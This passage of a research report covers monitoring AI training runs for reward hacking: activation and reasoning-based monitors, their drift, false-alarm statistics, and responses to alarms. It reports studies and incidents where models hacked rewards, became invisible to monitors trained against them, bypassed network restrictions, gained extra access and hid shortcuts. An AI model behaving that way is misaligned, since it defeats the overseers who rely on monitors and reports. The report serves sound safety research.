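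1. Use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a set of features of which only a few are active at once, to process the activations in the last four layers.
2. Fit a simple classifier to tell the hacking model's features from the ordinary model's.
3. Average the classifier's scores over all tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested the monitor on models it had not seen, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, using the F1 score, which reaches 1 only with no misses and no false alarms. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The lowest was for Llama with 5% hacking data, although the other two models scored about 0.9 at that level.

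The test used finished models, so it doesn't show when an alarm would have come during a run. The classifier also learned to distinguish two models trained on different datasets, so it may partly be detecting the style of the hacking data. Its average score would then rise with the share of such data even if the classifier couldn't detect hacking. A matched control like the one with extreme sports would help settle this.

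When the models reasoned before answering, the hacking signal was strongest early on in Llama and near the end in Qwen. A developer who read only the first part of the reasoning to save computation might therefore detect hacking well in Llama but poorly in Qwen.

### Does the measuring instrument drift?

Training changes the model that a monitor observes, and can change how much of the harm is visible. A monitor may therefore work better at some points in a run than at others, which we have ignored so far.

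Suppose a grader flags 2% of honest transcripts throughout a run. Early on, the model cheats on 10% of tasks and the grader catches 75% of the cheating, so it flags 9.3% of all transcripts. Later, the model cheats on 20% of tasks but the grader catches only 25% of the cheating, so it flags 6.6% of all transcripts. The lower flag rate looks like an improvement even though the model is cheating twice as often.

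Duzan and Stickland (2026) report a fall of this size in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They gave models coding tasks and let them choose the software library, then added an irrelevant remark, such as a complaint about how a library treats its contributors. If a model switched libraries, a monitor based on GPT-5 read its reasoning and judged whether the remark had influenced the switch. The monitor was told which remark to look for.

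They applied this test to checkpoints from two models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards.

| Model | Checkpoint | Switches where the monitor detected the influence | Runs in which the model switched library |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | Before training | 75% | 41% |
| | Step 20 | 75% | 28% |
| | Step 100 | 42% | 28% |
| | Step 480 | 50% | 33% |
| | Step 1,000 | 33% | 19% |
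| | Step 1,200 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | Before training | 88% | 77% |
| | Step 200 | 93% | 64% |
| | Step 350 | 94% | 68% |
| | Step 400 | 92% | 59% |

Detection fell steeply for OLMo and stayed high for GPT-OSS. Duzan and Stickland call these results illustrative because there are few checkpoints and few cases per checkpoint. They also note that training on reward hacking may have little to do with being swayed by irrelevant remarks. GPT-OSS trained for only 400 steps, so detection could still fall with more training.

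Another weakness of the comparison is that the detection rate covers only the cases where the model switched, and these differ between checkpoints. Suppose a model initially switches in 40 cases. In 20 of them its reasoning always mentions the remark, and in the other 20 it mentions the remark half the time, so the monitor detects 75%. If training stops the model from switching in the first 20 cases, the detection rate falls to 50%, even though the model's reasoning in the remaining cases mentions the remark as often as before.

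Detection rates can also change without any training. In the same study, seven other models faced everyday choices, such as which flight to book. When irrelevant remarks caused the models to switch their choices, the monitor detected 16% of the switches. With a system prompt that instructed the models to focus on practical factors, the monitor detected only 5%, although the models switched almost as often. If a developer rewrites the instructions partway through a run, a drop in flags may result from the new wording.

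### Re-testing the monitor

A developer can check the monitor by testing it on labelled examples at every checkpoint, much as factories check a gauge by regularly measuring a part of known size. But what has to stay fixed depends on the monitor.

For an activation monitor, the developer can keep a set of honest and dishonest texts and run them through each checkpoint. The texts and labels never change, so any change in the scores comes from a change in the model's internals. If all the scores rise together, the developer has to move the threshold. If the dishonest texts no longer score higher than the honest ones, the monitor has stopped working. For the trait monitor, the original contrasting instructions could serve as the reference set. There are 2,100 combinations of instruction and question, and none requires a written answer.

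If a monitor works by reading the model's reasoning, re-running it on old transcripts only reveals changes in the monitor, such as an update by its provider. Re-running it can't show whether the model in training has stopped mentioning what it does. To find that out, the developer has to give each checkpoint the same tasks and collect new answers. The developer must then label those answers using something other than the reasoning, such as a hidden test of whether the code works. Because the model won't cheat on the same tasks every time, the fairest comparison between two checkpoints uses only the tasks on which both cheated.

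The number of examples needed depends on how small a decline in the detection rate the developer wants to notice. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the formula for acceptance charts gives about eight cases of cheating to distinguish a detection rate of 75% from one of 25%, and about 220 to distinguish 75% from 65%. If the model rarely cheats, collecting that many at every checkpoint would take a lot of sampling, so the developer might pool several checkpoints or test only occasionally.

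Once the developer knows the monitor's current detection rate $s$ and false alarm rate $f$, the true rate of cheating follows from the share of transcripts flagged, $q$:

$$\frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example above, the monitor flagged 6.6% of transcripts, with $s = 25\%$ and $f = 2\%$. The formula gives $4.6/23$, or 20%, which is the true rate. But it magnifies any error in $q$, the share flagged. An error of one percentage point changes the estimate by 1.4 points when the monitor catches 75% of cheating, and by 4.3 points when it catches 25%. If the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate, the flags contain no information about cheating, and the developer needs a different signal.

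## How many healthy runs does a trustworthy alarm need?

To find out how often a monitor raises false alarms, a developer has to test it on healthy runs that weren't used to set its threshold. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) tested a monitor this way on three seeds of a small language model, and the monitor raised a false alarm on every one. Three seeds are far too few, because a developer needs at least 19 comparable healthy runs for a false alarm rate of 5%, and 59 to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher.

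### One healthy start, four continuations

Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, on Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers. With each seed, the model first trained normally for 300 steps. Wang then continued from that checkpoint in four separate branches of 600 steps, using:

- the same data and settings as before
- the same data at 15 times the learning rate
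- eight examples from the data, repeated over and over
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at eight times the learning rate.

Because the branches of each seed share a past, any difference between them arose after the fork, at a known step.

Every ten steps, Wang ran the same 256 held-out Dolly texts through the model and computed five statistics of its activations. Two CUSUMs tracked each statistic, one for rises and one for falls, and the monitor raised an alarm when any of the ten CUSUMs crossed its threshold. Wang set each seed's baselines and thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds. Wang also recorded the loss on the same texts, with a limit three standard deviations above its healthy mean.

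| Branch | First alarm | Loss passes its limit | Lead time for each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Repeated data | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| New domain | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460, 450 (all false) | Never | |

*All figures are in training steps, counted from the fork.*

The monitor detected all nine damaged branches within 60 steps, but it gave an earlier warning than the loss in only one of them, by a single measurement. The trait monitor for fine-tuning also gave little early warning. A developer would do better to track held-out loss for this kind of damage. It takes little compute to measure and needs no human labels, since the next word of the text is the right answer. But none of these branches tested for cheating or deception, which may not affect held-out loss.

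The false alarms came from differences between healthy seeds. In the seed with the earliest alarm, a key statistic was 814.2, compared with 812.9 and 813.1 in the other two, and the standard deviation was 0.5. This seed was therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above the other two from the start. At that offset, a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 gains 1.9 per measurement and passes a threshold of 12 at the seventh measurement, one later than the actual alarm.

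After seeing these results, Wang tried measuring each statistic's change since the fork instead of its level. This removed the false alarm on the seed with the offset, but the other two seeds still raised false alarms, and sooner, at steps 140 and 240.

### A rank that rises when the model gets worse

Most of the five statistics measure, in some form, how many independent directions a model's activations vary in. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

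$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Two directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 2, and a 90:10 split gives 1.4. RankMe, a common variant, uses shares of the standard deviation instead, so one dominant direction affects it less. For the 90:10 split, it gives about 1.8.

In image models, activations typically collapse into fewer directions as a model degrades, so developers treat falling rank as a warning. In Wang's repeated-data branches, RankMe, computed after subtracting the mean activation, instead rose by 65 to 74 points as held-out loss rose from about 2.6 to between 4.0 and 4.6. An alarm for falling rank never went off in 600 steps, and a developer relying on it would have judged the worst model to be the healthiest.

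A high learning rate lowered the same statistic by 5 to 16 points. A two-sided alarm catches both kinds of damage but gives roughly twice as many false alarms. The direction of the change helps identify the cause, but it can depend on details of the calculation. RankMe calculated without subtracting the mean rose in two of the three high-learning-rate branches.

A falling rank can also be harmless. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning in 612 runs. On one task, the robots kept improving even though the rank collapsed and a layer of the network that estimates future reward had more than three quarters of its units go inactive.

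Fast growth in the reward estimates was a better warning. In 64 runs of another task that differed only in seed, training diverged in 31. Ranking runs by this growth by step 15,000 of 80,000 placed a run that would fail above one that wouldn't 78% of the time. On a third task, it did so 98% of the time. The share of inactive units did no better than chance. Bu and colleagues had enough runs of one recipe to fit a stopping rule on some seeds and test it on others, where it saved about a tenth of the compute.

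### Better at mathematics, worse at instructions

In Wang's new-domain branches, the model improved at the task it was training on while getting worse at its old one.

| | Loss on mathematics | Loss on general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1.40 | 2.58 |
| Healthy | 1.38 | 2.54 |
| New domain | 1.10 | 2.98 |
| High learning rate | 2.25 | 3.23 |
| Repeated data | 2.63 | 4.23 |

*The last four rows give averages over the three seeds at the end of the branches.*

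In the new-domain branch, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token rose from 25% to 33% on mathematics and fell from 7.6% to 5.1% on general instructions. That branch counts as harmful under some reasonable criteria and successful under others. The high learning rate and the repeated data made the model worse at both, so almost any criterion would count those branches as harmful.

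This run is a success for a mathematics tutor but probably a failure for a general assistant. If the developer averages the two losses according to how people will use the model, the improvement of 0.30 outweighs the deterioration of 0.40 only when mathematics makes up more than 57% of use. Developers have to choose among these criteria before the run, because choosing afterward would let them justify either verdict.

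Whether the monitor's alarms count as early also depends on the criterion for damage. Before running the detector, Wang defined damage in this branch as a loss on general instructions at least 0.30 above that of the healthy branch. The three seeds crossed this line at steps 220, 190 and 220. The monitor's alarms came 160 to 200 steps before that. But they came 10 to 50 steps after the loss passed its tight statistical limit at step 10, so the loss still gave the earlier warning.

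Some of the increase in loss on general instructions came from the learning rate rather than the new subject. Wang tried several learning rates on one seed. At the normal rate, the loss ended only 0.05 above the healthy branch's, and the difference exceeded 0.30 only at eight times that rate.

### A run is one observation

Wang's thresholds were based on 120 measurements, 60 from each of two healthy branches. But all 60 measurements from a branch share that run's offset. Measuring every step instead of every tenth would have produced 1,200 measurements, but they would still have come from only two runs.

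Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) withdrew a claim for a related reason in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*. Earlier versions of the paper reported, based on 100 checkpoints from a single run, that a statistic of a model's internal state could predict how well the model would control a simulated moon lander. When they compared runs with the same data and settings, some collapsed and others didn't, and none of the 108 statistics they screened reliably predicted which runs would collapse.

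Healthy runs differ more on some signals than on others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark score of a 3-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek did so with all three seeds, but the share of answers without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. An alarm limit wide enough to allow that range would miss most harmful changes in that signal.

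To calibrate an alarm by run, a developer reduces each healthy run to one score, such as the highest value its CUSUM ever reached, and sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ runs. If a new healthy run is comparable to these, each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore exceeds the threshold with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The chance of a false alarm is one in three with two healthy runs and 5% with 19. These rates hold even if the readings aren't normally distributed. As *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) explains for robots, readings within a run can also be correlated, as long as the runs are comparable. But the developer must use other runs to decide beforehand how to compute the score.

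The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have drawn. There is a 38% chance that the set they did draw gives a true rate above 5%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that a guarantee for one particular set needs a further correction, which makes the detector less sensitive.

A developer needs 59 healthy runs to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no alarm in 59 healthy runs would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. The developer needs 59 runs whether they are used to set the threshold or to test an existing one. If one test run raises an alarm, the developer needs 93 runs in total, with no other alarms.

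| Healthy runs | Average false alarm rate | Rate that 95% confidence can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

*The threshold is the highest score among the healthy runs.*

Held-out loss raised no false alarms on Wang's three healthy branches, but by the same arithmetic, three clean runs are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 63%.

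Nuclear engineers also use 59 runs in safety analysis. They simulate an accident 59 times with varied inputs and take the highest result as a safe limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, show that such limits tend to be too cautious. In a normal distribution, 95% of results fall below 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but their limit from 59 runs was 2.313. A training monitor with its alarm threshold set too high in this way would miss more harmful changes.

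*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pal and Makai, 2004) points out another weakness: repeating the procedure can easily give a higher limit. With two sets of 59 comparable runs, the second has the higher maximum half the time. A developer who keeps drawing new sets until the limit is convenient loses the guarantee.

### Ten alarms at once

If ten independent one-sided CUSUMs each run for an average of 940 readings before a false alarm, together they raise one about every 94 readings. The 940 is an approximation, close to the exact value of 931 that SAS computes for one CUSUM. Over the 60 measurements in one of Wang's branches, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 47%.

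In theory, raising the threshold from 5 to about 7.5 reduces the chance to 5%, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 15 readings instead of 10. But Wang's thresholds were 12 or more and still failed, because the theory assumes that the developer knows each new run's healthy mean.

Setting the thresholds from healthy runs avoids that assumption. One way to do this for several tests is the union bound, which says that the chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances:

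$$P(\text{any of 10 alarms}) \le P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{10}$$

To keep the total false alarm rate across ten tests at 5%, each test can have a rate of at most 0.5%. If the threshold is the highest of $n$ healthy scores, this requires at least 199 healthy runs. With two runs, a test's observed false alarm rate can only be 0, a half or 1, so Wang couldn't verify a rate of 0.5%. If ten independent tests compare each of three seeds with a threshold set by the other two, there is a 95% chance that each seed will have the highest score on at least one test, so false alarms on all three are not surprising.

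The developer can instead combine the tests into one score per run, such as the highest value that any of the ten CUSUMs reaches at any step. An average false-alarm rate of 5% then requires only 19 healthy runs, however many signals go into the score.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on an image generator that sometimes copies its training images. The generator makes each picture in 18 steps, and the paper's detector checks for copying at every step. The union bound needs 359 healthy examples here, while a combined score needs 19.

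With 383 healthy examples and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the union bound gave false alarms on about 2% of new healthy examples, because scores at neighbouring steps tend to cross their limits together. The combined score had a false-alarm rate of 4% to 5% and usually detected copying earlier. Both methods caught more than 99% of copies. But these examples were generated pictures, which take little compute to produce, and collecting 383 healthy training runs usually takes much more.

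A combined score can also allow for drift. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots, uses the largest standardised deviation from a reference trajectory of successful attempts as its score. The runs used to set the limit must be separate from those used to build the trajectory, so a developer might use 20 runs for the trajectory and another 19 for the limit.

One erratic signal can spoil a combined score, because its extreme values raise the alarm threshold for all the others. Limiting the share of alarms that are false, a common approach when testing many hypotheses, isn't a good substitute. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that if nothing has changed and the developer stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false.

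### More runs can't fix a weak signal

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on the logs of 100 failed and 200 healthy runs from public projects. The failures included collapsed rewards and jumps in the loss that never recovered. They allowed each monitor false alarms on about one healthy run in five and took its threshold from other projects.

The best monitor, a set of decision trees that used statistics of the training curves, caught 41% of failures. A rule based on the gradient norm caught 30%, and one based on loss spikes caught 17%. The best language model, which also read the run's settings and code, caught 36%. This comparison excludes a rule based on KL divergence, which caught 51%, because KL divergence was also used to label 38 of the failures.

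Stopping runs on the best monitor's alarms would save 20% of the compute budget per failed run and waste 17% per healthy run, so it would save compute overall only if at least 46% of runs were going to fail. The more optimistic *What Broke & Why* says that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and it advises developers to set their limits before the run. Both could be right, because a sign that precedes most failures is still a poor alarm if many healthy runs show it too.

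### When only one run is affordable

A developer who can do only one large run can still get part of the evidence by branching from a checkpoint. In a run of 100,000 steps, for example, the developer could start 19 extra branches of 500 steps each that differ only in seed, which adds about 10% to the run's total steps. The main run's next 500 steps are comparable to these branches, so an alarm threshold set at the branches' highest score has an average false alarm rate of 5%.

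That rate covers only those 500 steps. The full run has 200 stretches of that length, and a 5% rate in each would mean about ten false alarms. The branches also need an independent test of their health, since they share the main run's data and rewards and may all learn the same harmful behaviour.

Complete runs of small models are affordable, but it is hard to show that they are comparable to runs of the large model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. At the largest size, two of the ten runs went wrong, with spikes in the loss and unusually low final accuracy. None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier in final accuracy. If the sizes were comparable, those 40 runs would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of runs go wrong.

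Patterns found in the weights of most of the smaller models also distinguished the two bad seeds at the largest size. But a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute.

The normal spread between seeds can also change with model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds become more alike early in training and then diverge. Larger models later grow more alike again, while smaller ones never do. Alarm limits based on small models could therefore be too wide late in a large run and miss harmful changes.

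Neither forks nor small runs show whether the alarm would catch real harm. To test this, the developer can plant a known harm in some branches. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses tasks with a known loophole and reports the share of seeds that end up hacking, which correctly treats the run as the unit. A model counts as hacking if answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if its accuracy falls below half its original level. The arithmetic is the same as for false alarms, so a detector that catches all ten planted runs could still miss 26% of such runs.

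Real harm may also develop at a different speed from planted harm. Deng and colleagues found that the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate markedly change how reward hacking develops. A model that hacks more often before training can take longer to learn to hack consistently. Wang chose a learning rate that made the damage gradual enough to study, because the model collapsed within 25 steps at 25 times the normal rate and recovered at eight times. A detector that catches the harm a researcher designed may therefore miss harm that develops more slowly or that nobody thought to plant.

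## What do developers do with alarms, and how does that change the monitor?

The monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in public consists mostly of reviewing transcripts, without control charts or alarm limits. Another model checks the transcripts for worrying behaviour, and researchers decide how to respond. Their response can make the harm rarer, but it can also make the monitor flag less of the harm that continues.

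### What developers watch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts across much of the training. Tools based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the transcripts and scored every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and transcripts at many points during training.

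In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to bypass network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut its task. It succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, the tools flagged the model for gaining more access to its environment than it was meant to have.

Anthropic's account of this review gives one rate for each behaviour, with no baseline, no trend over training and no level that would trigger an alarm. Changes in behaviour this rare are also hard to track during training. If 300,000 transcripts came evenly from 100 checkpoints, each checkpoint would average 1.5 attempts to get around the network restrictions. About one checkpoint in five would have three or more by chance alone, so even a doubling of the rate wouldn't stand out at a single checkpoint.

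For finished models, Anthropic usually compares results with those of earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one example. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of behaviour-test transcripts, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. The newest of four comparable models would have the highest figure a quarter of the time by chance, although the size of the jump makes chance less likely. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers know that the signal has changed but not whether the change is harmful.

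OpenAI has used GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, to monitor a frontier reasoning model during training. The monitor read the model's reasoning, actions and final outputs, and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests in coding tasks. OpenAI has also built 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure how well a model can be monitored through its reasoning, and uses them to study whether longer reinforcement learning makes such monitoring harder.

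### What the monitoring missed

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents when its staff used Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. These versions took reckless shortcuts and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic had found loosely similar reward hacking when it reviewed training, but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use. The incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, which were hard to imitate in its regular behaviour tests.

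Because the model's capabilities had grown so much during training, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company.

Tests can miss a model's attempts to get around restrictions partly because such attempts are rare. Monitoring of internal use detected them in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, so even a test with a few thousand realistic outputs would probably include none. Anthropic says it will repeat the exercise for future models, with more tests in the tools its staff use.

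### Four responses to an alarm

The least demanding response to an alarm is to run the full behaviour test on the saved checkpoint. Training can continue in the meantime.

If the test confirms harm, the developer can look for the cause by forking the run from a checkpoint before the change and training two sets of branches, one with the suspect data and one without. If harm grows only in the branches with the suspect data, those data are probably responsible. If it grows in both sets, it began before the fork or has another cause. Each set needs several seeds. Training three seeds per set for 500 steps each would add 3,000 steps, or 3%, to a run of 100,000 steps.

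A rollback discards all the training since an earlier checkpoint. The developer has to choose a checkpoint from before the harm began, which can be well before the alarm. If the harmful change starts at step 1,000 and the alarm comes at step 1,300, going back to step 1,250 keeps most of that change. The developer also has to fix the data or the reward, or the model may well find the same loophole again.

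A pause leaves expensive hardware idle and delays everything that depends on the run. It makes most sense when continuing is itself dangerous, for instance because the model can reach real systems while it trains. Anthropic's 24-hour hold was less disruptive because it restricted what the model could be used for without necessarily stopping its training.

### Why a noisy alarm can be useful

Suppose 5 in 100 alarms are real. A follow-up test costs \$2,000, a rollback costs \$100,000, and harm that stays in the model costs \$1 million to deal with later. The test confirms 90% of real alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. A rollback always removes the harm.

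| Response to every alarm | Tests | Rollbacks | Missed harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Roll back | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Test, and roll back if confirmed | 200 | 925 | 500 | 1,625 |

*Expected cost of 100 alarms, in thousands of dollars.*

The alarm cuts the expected cost by two-thirds if the developer runs the follow-up test, but without the test the developer would do better to ignore it. The alarm also saves money on testing. If the 100 alarms came from 5,000 checkpoints, testing every checkpoint would cost \$10 million.

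Rolling back immediately is better than ignoring an alarm only if at least 10% of alarms are real. Testing before deciding whether to roll back is worthwhile even if only 0.9% are real. If more than half are real, the developer should skip the test and roll back immediately.

These figures depend heavily on the cost of missed harm, which is the hardest to estimate. If that cost exceeds about \$18 million, rolling back after every alarm becomes the cheapest policy, because the follow-up test misses one real case in ten. The test must also make different mistakes from the alarm. If both rely on the model to write down its intentions, they will tend to miss the same cases.

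### How corrections hide a fault

Many factories correct their processes automatically, and these corrections can hide the fault that a control chart should reveal. Suppose a furnace should stay at 200 °C, but its heating element is failing. Without correction, the furnace would cool by 1 °C every hour. A controller measures the temperature each hour and adds enough heat to remove half of the shortfall.

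The shortfall stops growing at $1/0.5 = 2$ degrees, just as the gap behind a moving baseline does, so a chart with limits 3 degrees from the target would never raise an alarm. After 40 hours, though, the controller is adding 38 degrees' worth of heat. Engineers can catch the fault by charting the controller's adjustments as well as the temperature.

During training, developers can adjust the size of any penalty for cheating, the amount of corrective data and the number of tasks they repair. If the cheating rate stays at 2% while they triple the penalty, the pressure to cheat has probably grown, but a chart of the cheating rate alone would not show it.

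Anthropic changed its training of Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents, and believes the final model is greatly improved. In a risk assessment of the model, Anthropic also says it hopes to further reduce the rate of concerning behaviour during training. A lower rate would be easier to interpret with a record of the changes that produced it.

Unlike a furnace controller, which can't alter its thermometer, a training update can alter how the model appears to its monitor. When a developer penalises a model for triggering a monitor, training can reduce the penalty by making the model behave better or by making its bad behaviour harder to detect.

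If training makes the monitor miss more cheating, the absence of a flag becomes weaker evidence that the model was honest. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, and the monitor flags 90% of cheating transcripts and 5% of honest ones. An unflagged transcript has a 1.2% chance of containing cheating. If training lowers the monitor's detection rate to 20%, and it still flags 5% of honest transcripts, that chance rises to 8.6%, close to the 10% for an unchecked transcript.

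### Training against a monitor

Two studies from November 2026 measured what happens when researchers use a monitor's output in reinforcement learning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding, medical questions and short biographies, with ten seeds for each condition. The monitors were either graders or activation classifiers.

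In the coding tasks, most runs still ended in reward hacking when the researchers only penalised flagged answers. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Artificial monitors that erred at random 10% or 30% of the time did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate at the start. A real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, which the model can learn, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

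Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but made evasion more likely. Better monitor designs also reduced hacking. In the medical task, they lowered it to the level seen in training without the loophole. In the biography task, an improved grader suppressed it completely, but an improved activation monitor lowered it by only about 9 percentage points.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found a sharp difference between two ways of using a monitor. They built an activation monitor for a 20-billion-parameter model that hardly ever hacked. Another language model wrote examples of hacking and of honest work, and they fitted the monitor to the activations these texts produced.

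The researchers then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to hack over 360 steps of reinforcement learning. It flagged all 278 hacking answers and 14 of the 275 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning related to hacking, so some of the false alarms may have been useful. A monitor can therefore keep working through substantial training that isn't directed at it. But the researchers knew in advance which exploits to expect, and they had looked at the later model's answers when they chose the alarm threshold.

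Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used such monitors to guide new runs of 720 steps, with three seeds for each setting. In reward shaping, flagged answers get less reward, and the model learns from the reward as usual. With a direct loss penalty, the training software also calculates which weight changes would lower the monitor's score and makes them.

| How training used the monitor | Runs in which hacking stayed low | Stored hacking answers flagged at the end |
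|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, two monitors | 6 of 6 | Nearly all |
| Direct loss penalty, four monitors | 2 of 12 | None |

Under direct penalties, the monitors were as silent in the ten runs where hacking took hold as in the two where it stayed low, so their silence didn't show whether a model had learned to hack. One monitor's scores for individual tokens still separated hacking from honest text almost perfectly. A new threshold might have made that monitor useful again, but the researchers didn't test this.

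The reward shaping result is encouraging but limited. The experiment used only three seeds per monitor, so it could have missed even frequent failures. The final check used stored answers, so it doesn't show whether the monitors would detect new kinds of cheating by the trained models.

The two studies also differ on whether lowering the reward is safe, since many monitors in the first lost accuracy under ordinary reward penalties. One possible reason is that Ustaomeroglu and Qu fitted their monitors to examples of the exploits the model would later use. In the first study, a monitor fitted to examples from the coding task also suppressed hacking in every run that reused those examples' seeds. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and applied the penalties differently.

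### Should a signal be used in training?

The argument for keeping a signal out of training is that the developer needs independent evidence that a correction has worked. Anthropic partly follows this approach. Except for the review of training transcripts, its alignment assessments of Mythos Preview used none of the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios used in training. Anthropic also limits what it publishes about its test scenarios, because future models might learn them from their training data.

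Keeping a signal out of the reward doesn't protect it completely. In three of the coding runs, the accuracy of the grader used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three graders not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second grader is therefore a weak check on the first. A hidden test of the model's code would be a better check because it measures behaviour differently.

Developers can also train against a signal indirectly, by trying corrections until the signal looks good. Suppose each attempted correction has a 10% chance of removing the harm and, when it fails, a 5% chance of stopping the alarm anyway. A developer who keeps trying until the alarm stops will be left with undetected harm 31% of the time, even though no update used the monitor's score.

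The argument for using the monitor's signals in training is that observation alone doesn't stop the model from learning to cheat for reward. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, runs with reward shaping passed more new coding tests honestly than runs without it, so using the monitor improved the model as well as preventing harm. If a developer has a good monitor but refuses to use it in training, the model may learn a harmful habit that is hard to remove later.

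Fixing the task avoids much of this conflict, because it removes the reward for cheating without penalising the model for being caught. This works only if the developer can find the flaw in the task. If not, a reasonable compromise is to train against one signal through the reward and keep a very different one to check the result. Penalising a signal directly in the loss seems like a poor choice if the developer also wants to use that signal as an alarm.

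### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers can also lose a signal by mistake. Many try not to train on a model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), because penalizing what it contains can teach the model to leave things out. OpenAI built a system to detect such training automatically and scanned its past runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that some graders had been given the reasoning of the models they were scoring. This affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview and two other models.

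OpenAI concluded that showing graders its models' reasoning probably had only a small effect on the models. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the rewards the graders gave, and a score for how easy the models were to monitor stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

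Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed, saying that the evidence removed about 80% of its concern. But it described a case that both checks could miss. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score each time. That would be only 15 in every million of all attempts, too few to move an average, but the model might still learn not to mention the desire. OpenAI's staff thought this unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

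The reviewers also couldn't rule out a small effect across many attempts. Graders that saw the reasoning disagreed with those that didn't about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts disagreed with each other. That variation could hide a 1% effect. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research roughly guesses, such an effect could still have involved 1.5 billion of them.

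Even perfectly enforcing the rule wouldn't fully protect the reasoning. Redwood Research notes that training on final answers can change how a model reasons, and that new models sometimes learn from the outputs of older ones. Safety training may also have taught o3 not to express its thoughts about oversight.

### The case for outside assessment

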